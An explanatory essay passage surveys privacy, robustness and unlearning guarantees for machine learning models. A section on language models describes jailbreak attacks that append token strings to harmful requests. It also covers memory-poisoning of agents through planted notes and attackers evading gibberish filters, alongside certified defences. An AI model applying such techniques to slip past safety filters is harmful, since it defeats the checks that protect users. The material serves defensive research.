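### Could a language model mark the secrets?

Companies already use software to find personal details in text, so a developer could let a language model draw up the list and the map. Most tests of such software concern identifiers, which should be easy to find, but the software still misses some. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a public collection of 400,000 documents, compared four widely used detectors on 1,773 documents that people had annotated. The best detector found 97% of the documents with a US social security number, and the worst found 70%. The auditors recorded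 eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the four could detect.

Language models do better on a wider range of details, but they still miss many. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Its most sensitive category includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of these details and GPT-4.1 found 74%, while Presidio, which relies largely on fixed patterns, found 7%. Newer models would probably score higher.

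However, a better model cannot resolve disagreement about what counts as sensitive. Two people who checked the sensitivity levels in Vats and colleagues' data agreed in 90.5% of cases, but most of this agreement could have arisen by chance because one answer was much more common than the others. They scored 0.25 on a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

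People disagree even about identifiers. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel existing datasets to match. In one dataset, for five kinds including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the labelled examples had a label only in the original version. For example, the original annotators had labelled a string of letters and digits as a passport number although nothing in the sentence mentioned a passport. Hsu and Berlin asked two stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, to judge a sample of these disputed cases. The models agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of them, so many remained in dispute. Some benchmarks also use definitions that would exclude Priya altogether. SPY, for example, counts an identifier only if it belongs to the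 person who wrote the text.

Medical text can contain many sensitive details that are not identifiers. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes 128 potentially sensitive details in text that a medical language model had memorized. An automatic detector had missed 30 of them, mostly patients' genders. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition of identifying health information, so even a perfect detector built on that definition would have missed them.

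For clinical notes, a common benchmark is that software should find about 95% of identifiers, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026). This may be good enough for a detail that occurs once. A secret that occurs many times gives the software many chances to miss one. If it misses each occurrence independently, the probability that at least one stays unmarked is as follows:

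| Occurrences of the secret | Software finds 95% | Software finds 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 14% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 93% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.99% |

In practice, misses are correlated, because software that misses a phrasing once tends to miss it everywhere. This makes it more likely that the software catches every occurrence of some secrets, but also that it misses others completely.

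The consequences of missing a secret depend on the definition. With selective DP, an unmarked token goes through ordinary training, so no bound applies to it. Shi and colleagues tested this by inserting "My ID is 341752" into the training text ten times and using a policy function that missed the number. As their models got better at predicting text, they memorized the number more. At middling quality, selective DP leaked less than blanking out the detected digits, but for the best models the risk was high with both methods.

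With the method of Ganesh and colleagues, every example still goes through clipping and noise, so a missed one keeps some protection, but the linear program doesn't count it towards the cap. In the merger example, the 40 marked emails had a weight of 0.25 each, for a total of 10. If the software missed five more emails about the merger, each could have a weight of 1, and the true total would be 15. The proof would still be correct, because the two datasets it compares both contain the five missed emails unchanged, but it wouldn't limit what the model learns about the merger from them.

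### What a guarantee has to assume

Even with a perfect detector, people could still infer a secret from text that does not mention it. If Maya stops travelling, swaps her Thursday meetings and asks about the company's health insurance, a colleague may guess why. To rule out every such inference, a privacy definition would have to hold for every possible relationship between the secret and the rest of the text.

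No useful procedure can meet that standard, by a theorem that Machanavajjhala (2012) states in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, a lecture on his work with Daniel Kifer. A procedure is minimally useful if there are k datasets whose outputs a reader can tell apart with a probability close to 1. For any such procedure and any sensitive question with k possible answers, there is some process that could have generated the data for which an adversary who knows the process begins with all k answers equally likely and, after seeing the output, is almost certain to guess the right one.

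As a simple case with k = 2, suppose a model trained on the company's emails reveals whether staff complain a lot about parking. An adversary who knows that complaints are frequent if and only if Priya is ill can then learn whether she is ill. The connection is absurd, but a definition without assumptions has to protect against this adversary too, which requires the output to be nearly the same for every possible dataset. In Machanavajjhala's example, a published count of cancer patients would need so much noise that a hospital where everyone has cancer looks like one where nobody does.

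Differential privacy avoids this by comparing only neighbouring datasets, which amounts to an assumption about how records relate to each other. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, make such assumptions explicit. In their framework, an expert on the data specifies three things:

1. The potential secrets, which are statements such as "Bob has cancer".
2. The pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart.
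3. A set of probability distributions, each describing how the data might have arisen and what an adversary might believe.

A procedure M satisfies the guarantee if, for each pair of secrets s and t, each distribution θ under which both are possible, and each output z,

P[M(Data) = z | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · P[M(Data) = z | t, θ]

and the same holds with s and t swapped. The dataset is now random as well as the procedure. For an adversary whose beliefs match one of the distributions, the output changes the odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε.

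The choice of pairs determines which distinctions are protected. If the expert lists "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" as a pair, but does not pair "Bob is healthy" with "Bob is not healthy", the output may reveal that Bob is ill but not which of the two diseases he has. DP is the special case in which the secrets concern single records and the distributions are all those that make the records independent. Emails are not independent, since Tom's reply depends on what Maya told him.

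In principle, the framework could handle Priya's case better than a map of secrets. The expert would pair "Priya is ill" with "Priya is not ill" and supply distributions that describe how the company's emails would read in either case. These distributions would account for Tom's sympathy, the request for leave and the missed meetings, so nobody would have to mark them. But the expert would have to describe, in probabilities, how hundreds of people write to each other and how one illness changes what they write. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that leaving out a reasonable distribution produces a bad privacy definition. The expert would therefore have to foresee every way a secret might affect the text, which is also difficult, instead of finding every mention of it.

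*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses another weakness of Pufferfish. When several procedures run on the same data, the combined privacy loss can exceed the sum of their epsilons, which cannot happen under DP, and the protection can fail completely. In one of the paper's examples, applied here to Priya, a procedure publishes two complete email archives side by side. Priya is ill in the left one and healthy in the right one. One archive is real, and the procedure draws the other at random from the expert's distribution for the opposite case. Someone who sees this once learns nothing about whether Priya is ill, so epsilon is zero. If the procedure runs again, it draws a new fake, so the archive that stays the same is the real one and reveals whether Priya is ill.

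This example has one pair of secrets and one distribution, but adding more of either does not necessarily help. Bai and colleagues constructed one case in which every bit of the data is a secret and another in which the expert allows for a range of similar distributions. In both, an adversary needs only three runs on average to learn what the guarantee was supposed to hide.

They also proved what is needed to prevent such a collapse. For the epsilons of several Pufferfish procedures to add up as in DP, and to keep doing so when someone processes the outputs further, the procedures must satisfy DP-style inequalities, each comparing the output on one dataset with the output on another. The proof covers guarantees without a delta, and the researchers expect a similar result with one. Being able to add up privacy losses matters for language models because DP-SGD gets its guarantee by adding them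 up over thousands of steps. Analysing all the steps jointly can sometimes avoid the problem, but each combination of procedures needs a new analysis.

Bai and colleagues therefore recommend starting from DP and converting the result into a Pufferfish guarantee. For tables, they take a procedure that is DP for single entries, calculate how strongly a secret can influence the other entries, and derive the guarantee from both. To do the same for text, a developer would first have to decide what an entry is, which again means choosing a privacy unit.

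### Who tells what to whom

All these definitions treat secrecy as a property of a piece of information. Under contextual integrity, the theory that Brown and colleagues applied to Alice's divorce, secrecy depends on who tells whom. The hospital may tell Priya's insurer that she has cancer, but the insurer may not tell an advertiser.

The strongest case against every unit of text is that the DP inequality limits the probability of each output regardless of who reads it. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its emails. Maya asks it to draft a request for leave that mentions Priya's treatment, and Maya's manager asks it why she was away last week. The assistant should use the information for Maya and withhold it from the manager. If epsilon for the secret is small enough, the model has not learned about the treatment and cannot use it to answer either of them, but if epsilon is large, it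 may tell both. Changing the unit or epsilon cannot make the guarantee distinguish between the two requests.

A defender of DP can reply that anyone can query a public model, so its recipient is always the general public. The model should then disclose a fact only if everyone may know it, and a guarantee that holds for all readers prevents every improper disclosure but also blocks some proper ones. This is a good argument for protecting large units, such as everything a user wrote. It helps secret-level DP less, since someone still has to decide which facts to list as secret, and the answer can change. Priya might write about her illness in a patients' forum in March and tell her colleagues in October. A developer who trains a model in June has to decide whether the forum post made the illness public, and later changes to the list won't affect the finished model.

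When a model has a known group of users, the developer can account for who receives the information outside the training procedure. The assistant could look up emails when someone asks a question, and search only those that the person is already allowed to read. Under Ganesh and colleagues' definition, the trading company's model hides a secret algorithm from all employees, including the team that wrote it and would benefit most from a model that had learned it. The company could instead train a separate model for each team on the code that team may see, but it would then have to maintain many models, each trained on less data.

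## What does a certificate of robustness leave undefined?

A model can also fail without revealing anything private. If someone puts a small sticker on a stop sign, the image classifier in a self-driving car may classify it as a yield sign. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Developers first built defences against known attacks, but other researchers soon broke most of them. Certified robustness instead relies on a proof that, for a given input, the model gives the same answer for every altered version within a stated set, called the perturbation set.

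A certificate of robustness has the same three-part form as differential privacy, with the perturbation set in place of the privacy unit. Ideally, this set would contain every change that the model should ignore. Nobody can write down that set for photographs or sentences, so researchers choose one that is easier to describe, and the proof applies only to the set they chose.

### A vote among noisy copies

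For images, the perturbation set usually contains every image within some distance r of the original. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large r can be for a method that works with any classifier.

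To label an image, a program makes many copies of it and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every image within a distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

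Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50% and about 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the formula gives 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A change of that size could turn one pixel from black to white, or change each of 100 pixels by about 12% of the full range.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If someone alters the image by a distance d, the whole cloud moves by d. All we know about the classifier is that it gives label A to 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the border between A and B is flat and lies directly across the path of the cloud. To have 99% of the original cloud on the A side, this border must be σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99), or 1.16, away from the original image. After the move, the share of copies labelled A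 is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

which stays above one half until d reaches 1.16. Cohen and colleagues show that no other classifier with the same p_A does worse, so the result holds for any neural network, however complicated. They also show that nobody can certify a larger distance without knowing more about the classifier.

For a real network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a distance. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this took 110 seconds per image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the cost for 50,000 such images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The results were as follows:

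| Distance | Photos with a correct label and a certificate | Photos with a correct label when unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger distances but causes more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for every image. An image that someone has already tampered with can also get a certificate for the wrong label. The percentages in the table count only correct labels because the researchers knew the right answers, but a company using the model would not know them.

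### The connection with differential privacy

Randomised smoothing, as this voting method is called, grew out of DP. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and each pixel as a row. In the simplest version, neighbouring images differ in one pixel. The researchers added noise inside the network so that its output satisfies the DP inequality. If s(x) is a label's average score over the noise, then for any neighbouring image x′

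s(x) ≤ e^ε · s(x′) + δ

If delta is zero, changing one pixel can divide the winning label's score by at most e^ε and multiply a rival's by at most the same factor. The winning label therefore stays the same if its score is more than e^(2ε) times every rival's. For k changed pixels, group privacy replaces ε with kε. If ε is 0.5 for one pixel and the two highest scores are 0.99 and 0.01, their ratio is 99. Four changed pixels require a ratio above e⁴, or about 55, and five require a ratio above e⁵, or about 148, so the certificate covers any change to four pixels but not to five.

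The method of Lecuyer and colleagues uses the same inequality as DP-SGD, but it adds noise during each prediction to hide a small change to the input. It does not protect the training data. Cohen and colleagues later proved, without using DP, that the same kind of noise protects against larger changes to the input.

### When a stable answer is wrong

A robustness proof assumes that the right answer is the same for every input in the perturbation set. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used other researchers' model, which provably gives the original digit for 87% of the test images (its certified accuracy) after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

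Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the limit that turn one digit into another. A program altered 100 images, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the digits they saw:

| | Altered by a program | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| The certified model agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

The model still gave the original label for 96% of the images that the program had altered. The proof guarantees this stability, but the original label was no longer right for many of these images. The 12% is not an estimate of everyday accuracy, since the researcher edited those images to change the digit, but a certificate is supposed to hold against deliberate edits.

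Making models more robust made this problem worse. Of the images that the program had altered by up to 0.4 per pixel and that people now read as a different digit, an ordinary network matched people's answers for 51%. A network that other researchers had designed to withstand changes of this size matched them for only 8%, because the defence had made it ignore changes that people consider important.

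In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar trade-off in text. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Standard training to ignore harmless changes could make these models more likely to miss small changes that alter the right answer.

A smaller set reduces this kind of failure. When each pixel could change by only 0.3, editing by hand changed the digit in 26% of cases instead of 88%. But a smaller set also leaves out more harmless changes. If a greyscale picture is 224 pixels high, with a black left half and a white right half, moving it sideways by one pixel completely changes the 224 pixels along the border. Nobody would notice the shift, but its distance is √224, or about 15, which is about 13 times the certified distance of 1.16. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates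 based on such distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts in general.

This second failure is probably more common for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of distance 19. That is far larger than any distance in the ImageNet results above, although a smaller change could hide a small object.

A better distance could reduce both failures, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that eliminating them is as hard as solving the original task. Suppose we had a distance by which every picture of a 3 was closer to all other 3s than to any other digit, and likewise for the other digits. We could then label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so defining the right perturbation set would already give us a perfect classifier.

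### Synonyms, edits and added words

Words do not change by small amounts as pixels do, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have therefore built perturbation sets for text from lists of similar words or from limits on the number of edits.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied synonym substitutions in models that decide whether a film review is positive or negative. Each word has up to eight permitted replacements, chosen from nearby words in embeddings designed to keep opposites apart. A language model rules out replacements that make the text much less likely. Since every word can change at once, a typical review has about 10³¹ versions, far too many to test.

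Jia and colleagues instead calculated a limit on how much the replacements could change the network's output. For each word, they took the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its permitted replacements. Then, layer by layer, they calculated the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce. A review is certified if even the worst possible final score gives the right label. With their best model, 74.2% of 1,000 reviews were certified, compared with 0.1% for the same type of network after ordinary training, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

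Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler defence, making the model treat similar words as identical. But if one word is similar to a second, and the second to a third, all three then become identical. Such chains merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their method therefore compares every replacement with the original text and allows only one per word. Another 24,389 words had no similar word, so the certificate covers no replacement for them.

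Edit distance avoids the need for a list of synonyms. It is the smallest number of tokens that someone has to insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into another. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a smoothing method for it, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended the method to text classifiers with more than two labels. Instead of adding noise, a program deletes each token with probability p, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many such copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the resulting bound. If the winning label gets a share s of the votes for the original text, then after any r edits it gets at least

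s − 1 + pʳ

The reason is easiest to see with substitutions. With probability pʳ, the program deletes all r substituted tokens, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original. The edits can therefore affect at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of the votes. With s = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the winning label keeps its majority after six edits but possibly not after seven. With the same s and p = 0.5, the bound does not guarantee a majority after even one edit.

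High deletion rates make the certificate possible, but they also keep small words from having much effect on the classification. At p = 0.9, an inserted "not" survives in only one copy out of ten, so it can hardly affect the vote. This doesn't matter for sorting news articles into politics and sports, an example that *AdaptDel* (2025) uses, but it matters a great deal for telling whether a reviewer liked a film. The same perturbation set can therefore suit one task and not another. Short texts are a further problem, because only about two of the 23 words in Maya's email thread would be left in each copy.

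The third kind of set concerns chatbots. Some attacks add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check. Suppose someone may have added up to 20 tokens to the end of a prompt. The program runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original request, so if the filter flags that request as harmful, the program rejects the prompt whatever the attacker added.

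The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without additions. This rate was 92% with Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with a small classifier trained for the purpose. With Llama 2 and up to 20 erased tokens, 97% of safe prompts passed the filter.

The method also works for a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt. If the extra tokens can be scattered, the program has to try every combination. With the small classifier, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

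Kumar and colleagues guarantee only that the added tokens will never cause the program to let a harmful prompt pass. The program may still reject a safe prompt because a shortened version looks harmful. For example, "Write a threatening letter for the villain in my play" contains "Write a threatening letter", so if the filter flags the short request, the program must reject the long one too.

All three sets include some changes that alter the meaning and leave out others that do not. In these examples, each word counts as one token:

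| Perturbation set | Inside the set, but the meaning changes | Outside the set, but the meaning stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Send us your best offer" / "Send us your better offer" | "An excellent film" / "An excelent film" |
| Up to six edits | "The film is good" / "The film is not good" | "Nobody at work knows about the chemo" / "She has kept her treatment secret from her colleagues" |
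| One block of up to 20 added tokens | "Tell me how to poison a dog" / "Tell me how not to poison a dog" | "Tell me how to poison a dog" / "How does one poison a dog?" |

The first pair uses a replacement that Jia and colleagues allow in their illustration. The replacement is mostly harmless in film reviews, since "better" is still praise, but a program that processes business letters should distinguish the two versions.

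### Certificates for today's language models

Recent certificates cover larger models, but many still use the same kinds of set and apply to classification. *CertMoE* (2026) certifies language models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Its set contains all texts that differ from the original in a limited number of tokens. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), targets changes that preserve meaning, such as synonyms. They argue that earlier bounds were loose because nobody checked whether the randomly altered copies kept the original meaning. Their method groups the copies by meaning and filters out the noisy ones, which gives larger certified sets with less computation. The resulting proof is closer to what people care about, but it depends on software that judges whether two texts mean the same thing.

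Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attacker. SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attacker's added string always stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability estimated from data. This is more plausible, but the data come from known attacks, and a future attack may be more likely to still work after that many changes. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random variations of a prompt that preserve its meaning, with no attacker involved. It leaves long answers to future work.

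For AI agents, the set may consist of changes to stored text, since an agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions can retrieve a note that an attacker planted. *SMSR* (2026) presents a certificate that holds as long as the attacker controls at most a certain number of the notes the agent considers. This set is simple because it ignores what the notes contain, but as with record-level DP, one note may be a single sentence or a long document.

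When a model writes text instead of choosing a label, "the same answer" also needs a definition. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with attackers who tamper with the training data. An established defence splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote, so that one tampered example can change only one vote. This works for labels, but in generated text each token influences all later ones, so a guarantee for one token fails if an earlier token changes. Some changes also don't matter. In one of the paper's examples, the first word of a response changes from "You" to "To". The response is no more harmful than before, but a certificate for identical output would count the change as a failure.

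Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts and responses for harmful content. They consider finding a practical and meaningful definition of "nearby" texts an open problem, so they looked inside the model for a better set to check. They recorded the numbers that each classifier calculates just before its decision for thousands of toxic texts, and drew a box around those numbers. Because the final step of the calculation is simple, they only had to check the worst point of the box to know whether the classifier would flag everything in it.

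None of the three classifiers passed, because every box contained points that the classifier would treat as harmless. But nobody can turn such a point back into text, so it is unclear whether any real prompt would map to one.

Kezins and colleagues also measured how many new toxic texts their boxes contained, a check that few researchers run on their perturbation sets. The box for the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B contained only 23% of 100 toxic texts they had held back, so even if that classifier had passed, the certificate would not have covered most new toxic texts. The box for the classifier built on GPT-2 contained 83%. Describing the toxic region by probabilities instead of boxes raised the share for Llama to as much as 97%, but the certificate then gives only the probability that the classifier flags a text from that region.

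### Is a narrow certificate still useful?

Defenders of certificates accept that the sets are narrow. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that any model in a security-critical role must at least withstand small changes, as measured by a distance. A proof also ends the contest between attackers and defenders for one class of attacks. For example, some earlier filters looked for gibberish in prompts, and attackers got past them with added text that sounded natural. The proof for erase-and-check does not depend on what the added text looks like, so it also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

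Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they worry about how companies will use it. A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other security measures, while an attacker can choose a change outside the set the certificate covers. They suggest that the only reliable and useful signal from current methods is a missing certificate, which may mean the input deserves a closer look.

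The defenders have the better argument when the set matches a known threat, such as tokens added to a prompt. The certificate then covers that threat, and other measures can deal with reworded requests. Their argument is weaker when the set only approximates "changes that people would not notice". Tramèr and colleagues showed that such an approximation can be wrong in cases that the certificate counts as successes.

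Developers can at least test how good the stand-in is by showing people inputs from the perturbation set and asking whether the right answer has changed. This works well for digits. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images, so when most people saw a new digit in an altered image, the set clearly should not have included it. For synonyms, Jia and colleagues started from a list of replacements that earlier researchers had tested on people. If someone finds a bad pair, such as "best" and "better" in business letters, the developer can remove it from the list and run the proof again. Such tests give an estimate rather than a proof, because nobody can read 10³¹ versions of a review. The estimate also depends on who or what searches for the bad cases. At the same limit of 0.4, the researcher who edited digits by hand changed the digit people saw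 more than twice as often as the program did.

A privacy unit is much harder to test in this way. Comparing two versions of the company's email archive, one with Maya's first email and one without, would not tell someone whether the unit protects Priya. They would have to find every other email that hints at her illness and know which colleagues she has already told. People also disagree more about what is private than about what digit they see, as the poor agreement over sensitivity levels in the REDACT benchmark suggests.

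## What does provable unlearning delete?

Differential privacy and robustness certificates both require someone to decide in advance which changes the guarantee covers. Unlearning postpones that decision until someone asks a developer to delete particular data. European law lets people make such requests in some circumstances. Deleting the data from storage is easy, but a model already trained on them may still reproduce them. The training examples the developer must delete are called the forget set. Unlearning is provable if there is a proof that the model after deletion is the same as, or statistically close to, one trained without the forget set.

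The simplest way to unlearn data is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. But *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for language models with billions of parameters. Most research therefore looks for a way to reach the same result with less computation.

### Retraining one part of the model

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore compare probabilities in *Machine Unlearning*. Let A be the training procedure, D the data, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

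P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = P[A(D without F) ∈ S]

Their method limits how much of the model each example can affect:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, so that each example is in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, let the models vote.
5. When a request arrives, find the shard that contains the example, go back to the last copy saved before the example's slice, and retrain from there without the example.

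The proof is short because the other models never saw the example and the developer retrains the affected one without it. This works for any kind of model, but the guarantee compares the result with sharded training on the remaining data, and a vote among many small models may be less accurate than one large model.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Unlearning was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, which is harder, unlearning was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

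Sharding also saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. Eight requests for randomly chosen examples affect about seven of the 20 shards on average, and 60 affect about 19, so the developer has to retrain nearly everything.

### A correction instead of retraining

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow the two sets of probabilities to differ slightly. In their definition of certified removal, every set S of possible models must satisfy

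e^(−ε) ≤ P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] / P[A(D without F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

A looser version adds a delta, as in DP.

Corrected parameters can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal what was deleted. Suppose a classifier gives every word a weight, and a rare drug name occurs only in the deleted document. A model trained without that document would give the name a weight of exactly zero. If the correction leaves a weight of 0.001, anyone who inspects the model can tell that the name was in the data.

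The method of Guo and colleagues works for models whose error is convex, which here means that it forms a bowl with one lowest point when plotted against the parameters. Training finds this point, w. Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly, and a Newton step estimates the new lowest point from the slope and curvature at the old one:

w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the gradient of the deleted example at w, and H is the curvature of the error on the remaining data. Suppose the model is a single number w, chosen to minimize half the sum of its squared distances from the data 2, 4 and 9. Training gives the average, 5. To delete the 9, we calculate Δ = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 2, so the new value is 5 + Δ/H = 5 − 2 = 3, which is exactly the average of 2 and 4.

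The step is exact for squared errors. In logistic regression, a common way to sort items into two classes, the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses slightly. The direction of the miss could reveal something about the deleted example, so the developer hides it with noise:

1. During training, add a random tilt to the bowl, with standard deviation σ in each direction.
2. When a request arrives, take the Newton step.
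3. Calculate an upper limit on the slope that remains at the new point, which would be zero at the true minimum, and add it to a running total.
4. If the total exceeds σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)), discard the model and retrain from scratch.

In most of the experiments, ε is 1 and δ is 0.0001, so c is about 4.4 and the noise must stay at least 4.4 times as large as the accumulated error. DP-SGD scales its noise in the same way.

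One deletion from a film-review classifier took 0.07 seconds, compared with about a minute for retraining. A photograph classifier could handle over 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%. Among handwritten digits, deleting the oddly shaped ones required the largest corrections to the model.

The proof covers only linear models. In the film review experiment, a public language model, RoBERTa, turned each review into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier classified the reviews using those numbers. Deleting a review corrected the classifier but left RoBERTa unchanged, on the assumption that nobody needs to remove anything from its public training data. But a person whose forum posts are on the public web might well want them removed.

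Later work has improved the correction but kept this restriction. When a model has many parameters relative to the data, one Newton step needs so much noise that the noise damages the rest of the model. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that two steps need far less noise. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) extends the approach to data spread over many devices, but its proof still assumes a convex error.

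### Neural networks and language models

The error of a neural network is not convex. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works for networks of any architecture. It first shrinks the parameter vector to a fixed maximum length, which limits how far apart the old model and a retrained one can be. It then trains briefly on the remaining data only, clipping each gradient and adding noise. Each noisy step makes it harder to tell which of the two models the process started from. Once the guarantee reaches the required epsilon and delta, ordinary training continues without the noise.

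The noise at first cut the model's accuracy on a set of small photographs to nearly zero, but the model recovered faster than a new one could learn. With a random tenth of the data as the forget set and an epsilon of 1, this network of about 20,000 parameters needed 23 passes through the remaining data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. The advantage over retraining was small in a harder test with 100 categories, where the researchers retrained only the last three layers of a network whose other layers came from public data. They needed 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining.

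Koloskova and colleagues expect difficulties with very large models because the noise affects every parameter. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds the noise to one block of parameters at a time, which keeps the same guarantee and loses less accuracy. It still describes the use of certified methods in very large models as limited.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) reports exact deletion for a language model with billions of parameters. During training, a program records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves copies of the model. After a deletion request, it returns to the last copy saved before the first deleted example was used and repeats the training from there, replacing each deleted example with a blank that has zero weight. In a test with Pythia 2.8B, the program deleted 1,013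 of 20,256 records, and all 2,775,208,960 parameters matched those from a separate run without these records.

This took 3,136 seconds, and the original training had taken 3,183. If training goes through the data once and the m deleted examples are at random positions, the first is on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the program has to repeat a share of

m / (m + 1)

That is 75% for three examples and 95% for 20. The tests also covered only additional training of existing models. A developer who kept no such records during the original training cannot use the method.

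Abdullah X also found that "the model trained without these records" can mean several things. In tests with a smaller model, removing the records and packing the remaining text more tightly produced different parameters from leaving blanks in their place. Both are reasonable ways to train without the records, so anyone who claims exact unlearning has to specify which one they used.

Most work on language models offers no such proof. Researchers commonly train the finished model to do worse on the forget set, then test it with a benchmark. One benchmark, TOFU, contains questions about fictional authors the model should have forgotten. Abdullah X cites studies in which models that passed such tests still leaked private information, or quickly relearned what they had apparently forgotten.

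| Method | What someone has proved | Models in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded retraining | Same distribution as sharded training without the forget set | Image and purchase classifiers |
| Newton step with noise | Within e^ε of retraining, plus delta | Linear classifiers, some on top of public networks |
| Noisy training on the remaining data | Within e^ε, plus delta, of the same noisy process starting from a retrained model | Small networks, or the last layers of larger ones |
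| Replay | Identical to one specified run without the forget set | Language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Training against the forget set | Nothing | Large language models |

A benchmark can show almost no forgetting even when the deletion is provable. Abdullah X deleted 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples from a Llama model by replay, and the model's score on TOFU's main measure of forgetting stayed almost the same. The original model may have barely learned these examples, but the experiment lacked the comparisons needed to find out. If a model would have given the same answers without the data, an exact deletion should leave those answers unchanged.

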